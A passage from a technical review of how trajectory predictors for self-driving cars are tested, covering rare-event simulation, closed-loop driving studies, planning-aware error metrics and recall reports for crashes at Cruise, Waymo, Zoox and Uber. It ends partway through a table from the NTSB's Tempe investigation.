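The experiments have no separate, named predictor or planner under test, so the collision rates measure the generator. Researchers could test a predictor on these scenes by comparing its forecasts with the generated paths, but the "correct" path would then be another model's output. Even a well-calibrated predictor would do badly, as it would on recorded scenes chosen by their outcome, because drivers with the same history usually yield.

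### Sampling danger more often and correcting for it

Rare-event simulation also makes dangerous behaviour more frequent, but it keeps track of by how much. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of an encounter $x$ in real traffic, $g(x)$ its probability in the simulation, and $I(x)$ equal 1 if the vehicle under test collides and 0 if not. After $n$ simulated encounters, the estimated collision rate in real traffic is

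$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)} .$$

The ratio $f/g$ is the importance weight. The estimate is correct on average if $f$ is right and the simulation can produce every kind of encounter that could end in a collision.

For example, suppose another driver fails to yield in one encounter in 1,000, and the vehicle under test collides in 10% of those cases and in no others. The true collision rate is then one in 10,000 encounters. If the simulation reproduced failures to yield at their natural frequency, it would need about a million encounters to produce 100 collisions and estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

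Now let the other driver fail to yield in half of the simulated encounters. Each of these has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. In 2,000 encounters, about 1,000 drivers fail to yield and about 100 collisions follow, so

$$\hat{p} = \frac{100 \times 0.002}{2000} = 0.0001 .$$

The standard error is again about 10%, with roughly 500 times fewer encounters.

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (2016), Zhao, Lam and colleagues used importance sampling to test a simulated automated vehicle against drivers cutting in front of it. They modelled cut-ins from recorded human driving, then skewed the model towards risky ones. They estimated that 1,000 miles in the accelerated simulation contained as many challenging situations as 2 million to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. The vehicle model they tested was complete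 but simple, and the study did not test a trajectory predictor.

The savings depend on guessing correctly which encounters are dangerous. In the example, an encounter in which the other driver yields has a weight of $0.999/0.5 \approx 2$. A single unexpected collision in such an encounter would add 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the original figure. Long simulations make this worse because the weights of successive decisions multiply. Fifty decisions with a ratio of 1.2 each give a combined weight of about 9,100.

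The natural frequencies must also be correct. If drivers really fail to yield once in 500 encounters, the true collision rate is twice the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the error. This is the same problem as the unknown weights for hard scenes. The RCG and CounterScene results include no importance weights, so nobody can convert their failure rates into rates for real traffic. Keeping the most dangerous of 16 attempts also makes such weights harder to calculate.

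### Would anyone really drive like that?

When a predictor or planner fails in an altered scene, it may have a real weakness, or the scene may contain behaviour that never occurs on the road. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) object in *CrashAgent* that scenes made by adversarial methods often lack realism and cover only a narrow range of behaviour. Training on such scenes can also do harm, for example by making a vehicle brake for threats that don't exist.

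Some generated crashes are also unavoidable. If a car cuts in 5 m ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower, the vehicle behind would need to brake at $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ m/s², more than most cars can manage. Unless the vehicle behind can steer clear, the crash shows nothing about its predictor.

One approach is to impose plausibility limits, as Zhang and colleagues did, but limits on separate quantities still allow unrealistic combinations. For example, a driver who alternates between light braking and light acceleration can stay within every limit, although hardly anyone drives like that. Zhang and colleagues found that acceleration changed unusually often along their own altered paths, and they used this pattern to detect altered paths. A model of vehicle dynamics ensures only that a car could follow a path, so it still allows paths that no driver would choose.

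Crash data is better evidence of what drivers do. *CrashAgent* uses multimodal language models to turn the text and diagrams of US crash reports into simulator scenes. The manoeuvres come from the reports, but an optimisation step chooses missing values, such as speeds, so that the same vehicles collide as in the report. These values are consistent with the crash but were not measured.

Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, reconstructed speeds and distances from videos of 143 crashes in China. The study combined values from the ranges seen in rear-end crashes into 60,480 scenes for testing Baidu's Apollo, which is again a whole driving system and not just a predictor. Zhou reports that the adaptive search method found 84% of the safety-critical scenes, including 96.8% of those in which Apollo crashed.

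Each value is realistic by itself, but a combination may not be. At one extreme, the vehicle under test is travelling at 16.5 m/s, 13.5 m behind a car at 5.5 m/s, which leaves 1.2 s before a collision. It is unclear whether any of the 143 crashes resembled this. Crashes by human drivers may also be a poor guide to where an automated system fails.

Selecting recorded scenes avoids most of these doubts, because someone actually drove that way. SafeShift uses hypothetical behaviour only to score scenes, and tests the predictors on the recorded paths. The RCG results also suggest that recorded scenes can be hard enough. The driving policies completed 37.1% of the hard recorded scenes and 39% of the scenes generated with RCG, and acceleration was much more natural in the recorded scenes. But those recordings contain almost no crashes, and the recorded drivers can't respond if the vehicle under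 test does something different.

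## Driving simulations and human ratings: whether a smaller prediction error means safer driving

In SafeShift, two predictors with very different distance errors had almost the same predicted collision rate, but no vehicle acted on their predictions. To see how a predictor affects driving, researchers connect it to a planner that drives a simulated car. If the distance error on recordings is a good guide to safety, the predictors with the smallest errors should lead to the safest driving.

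### Eight predictors in one simulator

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with eight predictors in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* One assumes constant velocity and another constant acceleration. Two nearest-neighbour methods, KNN and S-KNN, look up similar past paths, and S-KNN also compares the surrounding traffic. The other four are neural networks, of which HiVT and LaneGCN receive a map and LSTM and S-LSTM do not. Tran and colleagues had chosen two more networks, HOME and DSP, but these ran too slowly to use for driving.

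The car drove in SUMMIT, which simulates dense traffic on real road maps, with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who react to one another. Tran and colleagues collected 59,944 scenarios from SUMMIT to train the predictors and measure their errors on recordings. For each predictor in each experiment, they simulated 50 drives along 50-metre routes, with random start and end points on four maps.

Two planners controlled the car's speed, while a separate controller steered it along the route. RVO is a simple planner that looks only a short time ahead and assumes everyone will follow the predicted paths exactly. DESPOT simulates many possible futures, including how others might respond to the car, and looks for the action that works best across them.

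The driving score averages safety, efficiency and comfort, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Efficiency is the average speed and comfort depends on jerk. Safety depends on the share of time that the ego vehicle spends less than 1 m from another road user:

$$P_{\text{safety}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left[d_t < 1\ \text{m}\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of time steps and $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest road user, measured between outlines.

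The average distance error on recordings, which Tran and colleagues call static ADE, had no significant correlation with the driving score under either planner, RVO or DESPOT. With DESPOT, less accurate predictors even tended to result in better driving. Counting only the best of several predicted paths strengthened the correlation with RVO, but it was still not significant, and with DESPOT larger errors still went with better driving. Dynamic ADE, the same error measured while the planner was using the predictions, correlated much more strongly with the driving score.

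### The dynamics gap

Tran and colleagues attribute most of this difference to what they call the dynamics gap. In recorded data, the ego vehicle's motion is fixed, whatever the predictor outputs. When the vehicle drives using the predictions, they change how it moves, and other road users respond.

For example, a recording may show an oncoming driver waiting while the ego vehicle crosses a junction. A prediction that the oncoming car will go first is wrong by many metres. But if a planner stops the ego vehicle because of that prediction, the other driver may well go first, as predicted. A prediction that matches the recording can likewise become wrong once the planner acts on it.

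Tran and colleagues calculated how much the correlation between prediction error and driving score changed when they accounted for each of several factors. Correlation coefficients range from −1 to 1, and a useful error measure should have a correlation close to −1 with driving score, since driving should improve as the error falls.

| Factor taken into account | Change with RVO | Change with DESPOT |
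|---|---|---|
| Dynamics gap | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Several predicted paths instead of one | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Only road users who may affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Road users with missing observations | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Total disparity | 1.00 | 1.65 |

The dynamics gap therefore accounts for 77.0% of the total with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. The factors overlap, so their shares can add up to more than the total. With RVO, the first two sum to 1.47, compared with a total of 1.00.

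If the total is the distance from a perfect correlation of −1, static ADE had a correlation of about 0 with the RVO planner and 0.65 with the DESPOT planner, and dynamic ADE had correlations of −0.77 and −0.51. With only eight predictors, a correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the result for dynamic ADE is significant with RVO but not with DESPOT. Static ADE's correlation of about 0 with RVO is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.7, so the experiment can't rule out that static error is a fairly good guide.

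Measuring Dynamic ADE also requires the closed-loop simulation that it might otherwise replace. Part of its correlation with driving performance could come from the routes. If one predictor happened to get more crowded routes than another, its errors would probably be larger and the car would probably drive worse, even if the errors did not cause the bad driving.

### Computing time

A second set of experiments limited DESPOT's planning time. At 30 Hz, the simulation ran in real time. At 3 Hz, the planner had ten times as long for each simulated step, and at 1 Hz it had thirty times as long. The table gives the driving score, where higher is better.

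| Predictor | Time per prediction | 30 Hz | 3 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| KNN | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the two simplest predictors led to the best driving by a wide margin. DESPOT needs new predictions for the different futures it considers, and at 30 Hz it has only 33 ms per step. If the predictions run one after another, that is enough time for about 33 constant-velocity predictions but only one from HiVT. RVO makes only one prediction per step, so extra time made no difference.

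With more time to compute, HiVT nearly matched constant velocity, scoring 0.753 against 0.761 at 1 Hz. Slow computation therefore explains most of HiVT's disadvantage in real time, but its greater sophistication brought no visible gain even when it had more time. A faster computer or a planner that needs fewer predictions would make the networks more competitive.

Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad set a similar time limit in tests on real sensor data (*Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, 2024). They replayed 4 hours and 15 minutes of recordings from a self-driving car in the centre of Tartu, Estonia, through the car's own software. Four pedestrian predictors received automatically detected tracks and had to finish within 0.4 s on a laptop. The networks had been trained on older pedestrian datasets, so the test data were also unfamiliar to them.

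With one guess each, no predictor beat constant velocity, which had an average error of 1.61 m. PECNet came closest with 1.75 m. With ten guesses, GATraj's error fell from 1.87 m to 0.92 m, while MUSE-VAE could not produce ten in time. Shorter histories, which are common when a pedestrian appears close to the car, increased the error. PECNet's error with five guesses rose from 1.64 m to 2.04 m when it received two past positions instead of eight. Zabolotnii and colleagues, following Tran and colleagues, call their measure dynamic because they update it as the data comes in. But the measure does not capture the dynamics gap, because pedestrians in a replay cannot respond to the car.

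### What a driving score hides about collisions

Safety makes up only a third of the score in the SUMMIT experiments. Suppose one predictor scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for both efficiency and comfort, and another scores 0.5 for safety, 0.8 for efficiency and 0.7 for comfort. The first averages 0.63 and the second 0.67, so the predictor that keeps the car further from other road users ranks lower.

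The safety part measures how long the car is within 1 m of another road user, rather than counting collisions. Tran and colleagues set this limit because DESPOT rarely caused collisions. A car that waits in a queue for 10 s, 0.8 m from its neighbour, adds 10 s to the unsafe time, while a car that approaches a pedestrian at 10 m/s adds only 0.1 s before it hits them. The measure therefore gives the harmless wait a hundred times as much weight as the final approach to a crash.

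### Newer predictors and a more cautious planner

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) reported collisions separately and tested more recent predictors in *Closing the Loop*. They trained MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, along with a smaller "Mini" version of each, on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and Shifts. They then ran driving simulations in nuPlan, whose recordings they had kept out of training. For comparison, they included simple kinematic predictors and an oracle that has access to the recorded future.

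The test used 50 15-second scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user were on course to reach a conflict point within 3 s of each other. The other road users followed their recorded trajectories and did not respond to the ego vehicle. This setup makes the comparison between predictors cleaner but leaves out the interaction that Tran and colleagues consider most important.

One planner, MPCC, uses only the most probable path of each road user. The other, RBMPCC, makes separate plans for different predicted outcomes but requires them all to start with the same movements. If an oncoming car may or may not turn, RBMPCC can slow its own vehicle slightly and choose between its plans later.

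In the table, minADE is measured in metres on ordinary nuPlan recordings, and the driving score runs from 0 to 1. The kinematic row gives two errors, one for a constant-velocity model and one for a version with six simple manoeuvres.

| Predictor | minADE | Collisions, MPCC | Score, MPCC | Collisions, RBMPCC | Score, RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.64 | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
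| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.57 | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.57 | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| AutoBot | 0.69 | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.05 | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| Kinematic | 3.00 / 1.85 | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

Even with perfect predictions, MPCC collided in 12% of the scenes. Switching to RBMPCC reduced collisions for every predictor, from 14% to 5% on average, but the vehicle drove about 1 m/s slower. In this experiment, the choice of planner affected collisions far more than the choice of predictor.

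Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that beyond a certain accuracy, further improvements do not necessarily lead to better driving. They cite MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR but scores higher with RBMPCC. The collision counts are small, though, since each scene counts for 2%. MTR collided in four scenes and MTR-Mini in one. With MPCC, MTR collided in six scenes and MTR-Mini in eight, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that the smaller version consistently drives better.

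The same table also shows that RBMPCC generally drove better with more accurate predictors. Leaving out the oracle, the correlation between minADE and its driving score is about −0.87. Much of this comes from the kinematic predictor, and the correlation among the six networks alone is about −0.5. With MPCC the correlation is close to zero, presumably because that planner ignores all but one predicted path and so can make little use of a good set of six paths.

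With the RBMPCC planner, though, the correlation between prediction error and collisions is about −0.3, so the less accurate predictors had slightly fewer collisions. This is probably noise, since each predictor had only one to four collisions, but the better scores of the accurate predictors still do not show that they were safer. AutoBot, which had the lowest predicted collision rate in *ControlledShifts*, collided at least as often as MTR and Wayformer with either planner.

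Another possible cause of AutoBot's low scores with MPCC is that its predictions changed more from one moment to the next than those of MTR or Wayformer. If several paths have nearly equal probabilities, the most probable one can keep switching, and a planner that uses only that path has to keep changing its plan. Bouzidi and colleagues found that this inconsistency mattered more with MPCC than with RBMPCC, whereas Tran and colleagues had found that it correlated only weakly with driving performance.

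In the same experiment, Wayformer's error grew much more in difficult, interactive scenes than on a new dataset. Its minADE was 0.50 m on the datasets it trained on, 0.57 m on nuPlan recordings and 0.87 m during the simulated drives. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which collected drivers' reactions to imminent collisions in a driving simulator, shows a larger gap. MTR's minFDE was 5.19 m on these scenes even after retraining on them, compared with 1.04 m on ordinary Waymo data. Because MTR was retrained, unfamiliarity can't be the main explanation, although the two datasets differ in size and in other ways.

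### When accuracy and driving improve together

Two studies of scale give a more favourable view of open-loop accuracy. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, trained one family of prediction networks at a range of sizes and then converted the networks into driving policies that follow a given route. As the computing power $C$ used for the initial training grew, the number of failures $\eta$ in closed-loop simulation fell as a power law:

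$$\eta \propto C^{-\alpha}.$$

With an exponent of 0.1, for example, ten times the computing power would reduce failures by 21%. The open-loop errors followed a similar curve, and *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* cites this as evidence that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

The report notes that the studies that found no such connection compared different models. Within one family, a larger network is better at the same task in the same way, so its distance error and its driving can improve together. MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot differ in how they spread their guesses, assign probabilities and change their predictions over time, much of which the distance error does not measure. The result is therefore more useful to a developer deciding whether to train a larger version of an existing network than to one choosing between two designs.

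*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar trend when it varied the amount of training data. One type of driving policy learned by imitating recorded drivers and another by trial and error in simulation, and each was trained with three random seeds. In new scenes in the GPUDrive simulator, vehicle collisions and departures from the road became rarer as the number of training scenes grew, though the imitating policy's improvement levelled off at about 20,000 scenes. Collision and off-road rates are more direct evidence about safety than a combined score, and the repeated training makes it less likely that one lucky run produced the trend.

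In both studies, however, the network under test plans the ego vehicle's own path. A predictor that forecasts other road users' paths for a separate planner can fail in ways these tests do not cover, for example by giving the planner six paths it cannot use.

Open-loop tests also cannot detect compounding errors in a driving policy, according to *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), because they score single predictions against a recording. If a small mistake moves the ego vehicle 20 cm towards the kerb, the next prediction starts from a position slightly less typical of the training data, and the next mistake may be larger. The vehicle thus produces its own distribution shift. To test this, the study lets a network's predictions control the ego vehicle, with new predictions at regular intervals, while the surrounding traffic follows its recording.

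### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Closed-loop simulation is resource-intensive, so some researchers instead try to adjust the error measured on recordings to reflect what matters to the planner. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, give more weight to errors for road users who influence the ego vehicle's plan.

They first learn a cost function from human driving. It assigns a cost to leaving the lane, to large control inputs and to coming close to others, with weights chosen so that the lowest-cost path resembles what human drivers did. They then calculate how strongly the cost would change if the predicted position of road user $i$ moved slightly. This is the sensitivity $g_i$. One version of the weighted error for $N$ road users is

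$$\text{weighted ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 + \frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}\right)\mathrm{ADE}_i .$$

For example, the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian 20 m ahead who is about to step onto the road, while another car is driving away in the far lane. Predictor A has an error of 0.5 m for the pedestrian and 2 m for the car. Predictor B has an error of 2 m for the pedestrian, whom it expects to stay on the pavement, and 0.5 m for the car. Both have an average error of 1.25 m.

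If the sensitivities are 0.9 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the car, the weights are 1.9 and 1.1. The weighted error is then

$$\frac{1.9 \times 0.5 + 1.1 \times 2}{2} = 1.58\ \text{m}$$

for A and 2.18 m for B, or 38% more. The weighting correctly identifies B's error as the more serious one.

However, Ivanovic and Pavone calculate the sensitivity at the predicted position. Since B predicts that the pedestrian will stay out of the way, the sensitivity there might be only 0.1. Both weights would then be 1.5, B's weighted error would fall to 1.88 m, and the difference from A would shrink to 19%. The metric can therefore give too little weight to an error when the predictor misses a danger.

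This problem is worse in one of the paper's own examples, where another vehicle is coming straight at the ego vehicle and two predictions for it have the same distance error. One prediction veers into the ego vehicle's intended path and has a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other steers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. The true path has a sensitivity of 0.57. The weight in this example is 1 plus any excess over the true sensitivity, so the first prediction gets 1.33 and the second gets 1. (The paper calls the first error 25% higher, but these weights make it 33% higher.) Yet the second prediction is the one that might lead a planner not to brake. If the weight used the absolute difference from the true sensitivity, the two predictions would get almost the same weight, 1.33 and 1.36.

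Weighting errors by sensitivity on nuScenes showed that the most probable predictions of Trajectron++ were most accurate for the vehicles that influenced the plan most. An unweighted average can therefore also make a predictor look worse than it is where accuracy matters. Ivanovic and Pavone say their measure gives a better estimate of closed-loop performance, but their experiments do not compare the weighted errors of different predictors with the resulting driving.

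In *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) use the planner to set the weights during training. One of their methods replaces a predicted path with the true one and checks how much the ego vehicle's control changes. In the example, the car continues at 10 m/s under B's forecast, but given the pedestrian's true path it must brake at $10^2/(2 \times 20) = 2.5$ m/s² to stop in time. Replacing the forecast for the other car changes nothing. The pedestrian therefore gets nearly all the extra weight, even though B had predicted no conflict. Their other method takes the weights from a network that learns which road users attend to one another. McAllister and colleagues report that their weights improved overall driving performance in suburban scenes in the CARLA simulator. However, the weights depend on a particular planner, which Ivanovic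 and Pavone had tried to avoid.

Regret measures how much better the ego vehicle could have done. If $y$ is what the other road users did and $R(a,y)$ is a score for the ego vehicle's action $a$, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_a R(a,y) - R(a_{\text{taken}},y).$$

Suppose braking for the pedestrian scores 8 and driving on scores 1. The car brakes with A's forecast, for a regret of 0, but drives on with B's, for a regret of 7. If a truck cuts in so closely that even the best action scores only 2, a car that takes that action still has a regret of 0. A method that looks only for low scores would wrongly attribute this one to the predictor.

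*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) uses this idea to find prediction failures that affected the whole system. It also proposes a version that uses probabilities instead of scores, comparing the probability of the vehicle's action with that of the most likely action in the same situation. This avoids comparing scores from very different situations. The scenes with the largest average distance errors overlapped by only 35% with those selected by the regret measures, so choosing scenes to inspect by distance error alone would miss many in which a bad prediction led to a bad decision.

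### Rewarding a wide range of predictions

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose that accuracy should count most in simple traffic, while in critical situations a predictor should cover many possible movements. Their measure, ED-Eva, combines the two:

$$\text{score} = P_c \cdot \text{GAD} - (1-P_c)\cdot \text{ADE}.$$

A network estimates $P_c$, the probability that the scene is critical, from 15 time steps of motion of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. GAD measures the spread of the predicted paths. At each time step, Da and colleagues fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the predicted positions, combine them into one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and take $\sqrt{\det \Sigma}$, which is proportional to the area of an ellipse around the predictions. They then average this value over all time steps and predictions.

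If the standard deviation is 4 m along the road and 1 m across it, the result is 4 × 1 = 4 m². If it is 6 m along the road and only 0.1 m across, the result is 0.6 m², less than the 1 m² for a standard deviation of 1 m in both directions. A predictor therefore scores low when its predictions vary in whether a car brakes but not in which lane it takes, even though the uncertainty about braking matters greatly to a vehicle crossing ahead. Conversely, predicted paths that lead onto the pavement or into buildings raise the score in critical scenes. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to what traffic could physically reach.

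Da and colleagues tested the measure on 9,059 nuScenes scenes, using a single Frenet planner that received six predicted paths for each road user. The learned predictors had been trained on Waymo data. The table gives correlations with a combined driving score and with unsafety, which is based on collisions. They reversed the sign of the distance errors so that a higher value is better for every measure. A good measure should therefore correlate positively with the driving score and negatively with unsafety.

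| Measure | Driving: MTR | Driving: AutoBot | Driving: Wayformer | Unsafety: MTR | Unsafety: AutoBot | Unsafety: Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| minADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ED-Eva | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.11 |

The correlations for the distance errors have the wrong sign. ED-Eva's correlations have the right sign in every column, but they are weak. Squaring them shows that ED-Eva accounts for at most 7% of the variation in driving and 3% in unsafety.

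Each column contains only one predictor, so the correlations must be calculated across scenes. They show whether the car drives better in scenes where a given predictor scores better, not whether a better-scoring predictor leads to better driving. Traffic speed could explain the odd result for distance error. In a queue, everyone moves slowly, so the errors are small, but the ego vehicle makes little progress and gets a poor efficiency score. On an open road, both the errors and the efficiency are higher. This fits the figures, in which small errors went with low efficiency for all three predictors.

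ED-Eva's stated purpose is to help developers choose a predictor. To show that it does, Da and colleagues would need to rank many more than three predictors by ED-Eva and compare that ranking with how well a vehicle drives with each one.

### What people consider a threat

People can judge a path without a simulated crash. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked annotators to compare a planner's path for the ego vehicle with the path a human expert drove, and to say whether the planner's path added a threat. The study therefore evaluates planned ego paths, not predictions of other road users' motion, and its displacement error is the distance between the planned path and the expert's.

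The 151 scenes come from a Waymo dataset of unusual and difficult situations. Annotators saw images from several cameras and could answer yes, no or not sure. They were told to count plausible future risks as well as immediate ones. The three annotators from the research team agreed in 79% of cases. Two annotators from outside the project were less consistent, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a lack of training. The labels therefore reflect one group's fairly strict idea of safe driving.

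| Planner | Displacement error over 5 s | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine stayed closest to the expert's path but added threats most often, while RAP strayed furthest and added them least often. However, the differences in displacement error are small, and three planners are too few to establish a general relationship. About half of Poutine's threats fall into a category for poor driving quality, so the 65% is not a rate of dangerous driving. Sun and colleagues found that larger displacement errors went with more threats among a single planner's paths, especially over five seconds rather than three. The relationship was weaker across different planners.

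The dataset has its own human rating, the rater feedback score, which depends on how close a planned path is to paths that people have already rated. This score was a worse guide to safety than displacement error. Annotators found an added threat in 40% of the scenes in the highest-scoring group.

Sun and colleagues also asked whether a measure picks out the same hard scenes for Poutine and RAP. The table shows the percentage of one planner's worst scenes that were also among the other's worst.

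| Worst share of scenes | By displacement error | By rater feedback score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 56% | 25% |
| 30% | 59% | 54% |
| 50% | 61% | 70% |

Which measure looks more consistent depends on the threshold. At 10%, displacement error looks much more consistent than the rater score, with 9 of 16 scenes in common compared with 4 of 16. At 50%, the rater score looks more consistent. The overlap expected by chance is about equal to the share of scenes selected, so 56% at the 10% threshold is far above chance, while 61% at the 50% threshold is only slightly above it.

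These overlaps are between two planners, so they do not directly measure how many of the worst scenes contained a labelled threat. Sun and colleagues compared scenes with the threat labels only for the worst half of the scenes, and found limited agreement for both measures.

Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes in which RAP did, but a random selection of scenes would have given about 65%, because Poutine added a threat in 65% of all scenes. Sun and colleagues take the 73% overlap as evidence that their threat labels identify hard scenes more reliably than the other measures. Compared with chance, however, the worst 10% of scenes by displacement error were more consistent between RAP and Poutine.

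## Recalls and crash investigations in which prediction failed

Recall reports and crash investigations show that wrong predictions have contributed to collisions on public roads. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect files a recall report with the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For driving software, the remedy is usually an update, and the number of vehicles recalled includes every vehicle that ran the affected version, whether or not it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes and does not assign fault.

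### Two crashes in San Francisco

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, a unit of General Motors, was turning left across oncoming traffic. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (Cruise, 2022) describes an oncoming car doing about 64 km/h in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 40 km/h. The software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so it braked hard in the junction. The other driver went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reported two injuries. Cruise updated the software in all 80 affected vehicles and said that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

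Prediction and planning are hard to separate in this case. Cruise describes the defect as the hard braking, which came from a component called the reflexive planner, but the remedy includes better prediction. The prediction may have been reasonable. Most drivers in a turn-only lane do turn, so a well-calibrated predictor would also have given the turn a high probability, and one driver going straight doesn't show that the probability was wrong.

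On 23 March 2023, another driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The bus was braking, but the software assumed that the bus's hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section along. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 16 km/h, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*, which calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists three conditions for the error. The software had to see both sections of the bus, the rear section then had to hide the front one, as it did when the bus pulled out from a stop, and the bus then had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. Two days after the crash, Cruise updated the software in all 300 affected vehicles.

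Cruise calls this a prediction error, although tracking a hidden object is often part of perception. A software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, introduced the fault, rather than any change in traffic.

### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

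The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo (2024) attributes this to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, but does not say where the software predicted the pickup would go. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move in the direction its wheels or body pointed, and so leave the lane. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

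Two Waymo cars failed in the same way within minutes of each other, in a type of encounter that Waymo describes as exceptionally rare. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same scene, so a rare configuration that stays on the road can cause several collisions.

### Avoiding collisions that weren't coming

An empty robotaxi run by Zoox, an Amazon company, crashed in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 because its software wrongly predicted that a car creeping out of a driveway would enter the robotaxi's lane. Zoox reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" in such situations. The robotaxi slowed down and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car. But the car stopped in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard and hit it, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit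 Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025). Nobody was injured. Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 64 km/h and updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

A best-of-K error could miss this failure. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.95 to the car driving on and 0.05 to the car stopping, and the stopping path is accurate, its minFDE is close to zero. Brier-FDE would add a penalty of $(1-0.05)^2 = 0.90$, which is much larger than an error of a few centimetres.

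The crash also shows that predicting a conflict is not always the safer mistake. It can be safer if the planner responds by slowing down in its own lane, but here the planner also steered towards the place where the other car stopped.

Braking alone can cause a crash. Zoox described two collisions in April 2024 in which motorcycles hit its test vehicles from behind. In Las Vegas, the software had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside the vehicle. In San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind the vehicle and moved across its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. The San Francisco case is more clearly a prediction error, since a planning error could also explain the braking in Las Vegas.

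NHTSA investigated 258 Zoox vehicles and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking contributed to four collisions, three of which involved injuries. Zoox updated its test vehicles in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November, then filed a recall report in March 2025.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The most detailed account is of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at 72 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

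| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
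| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
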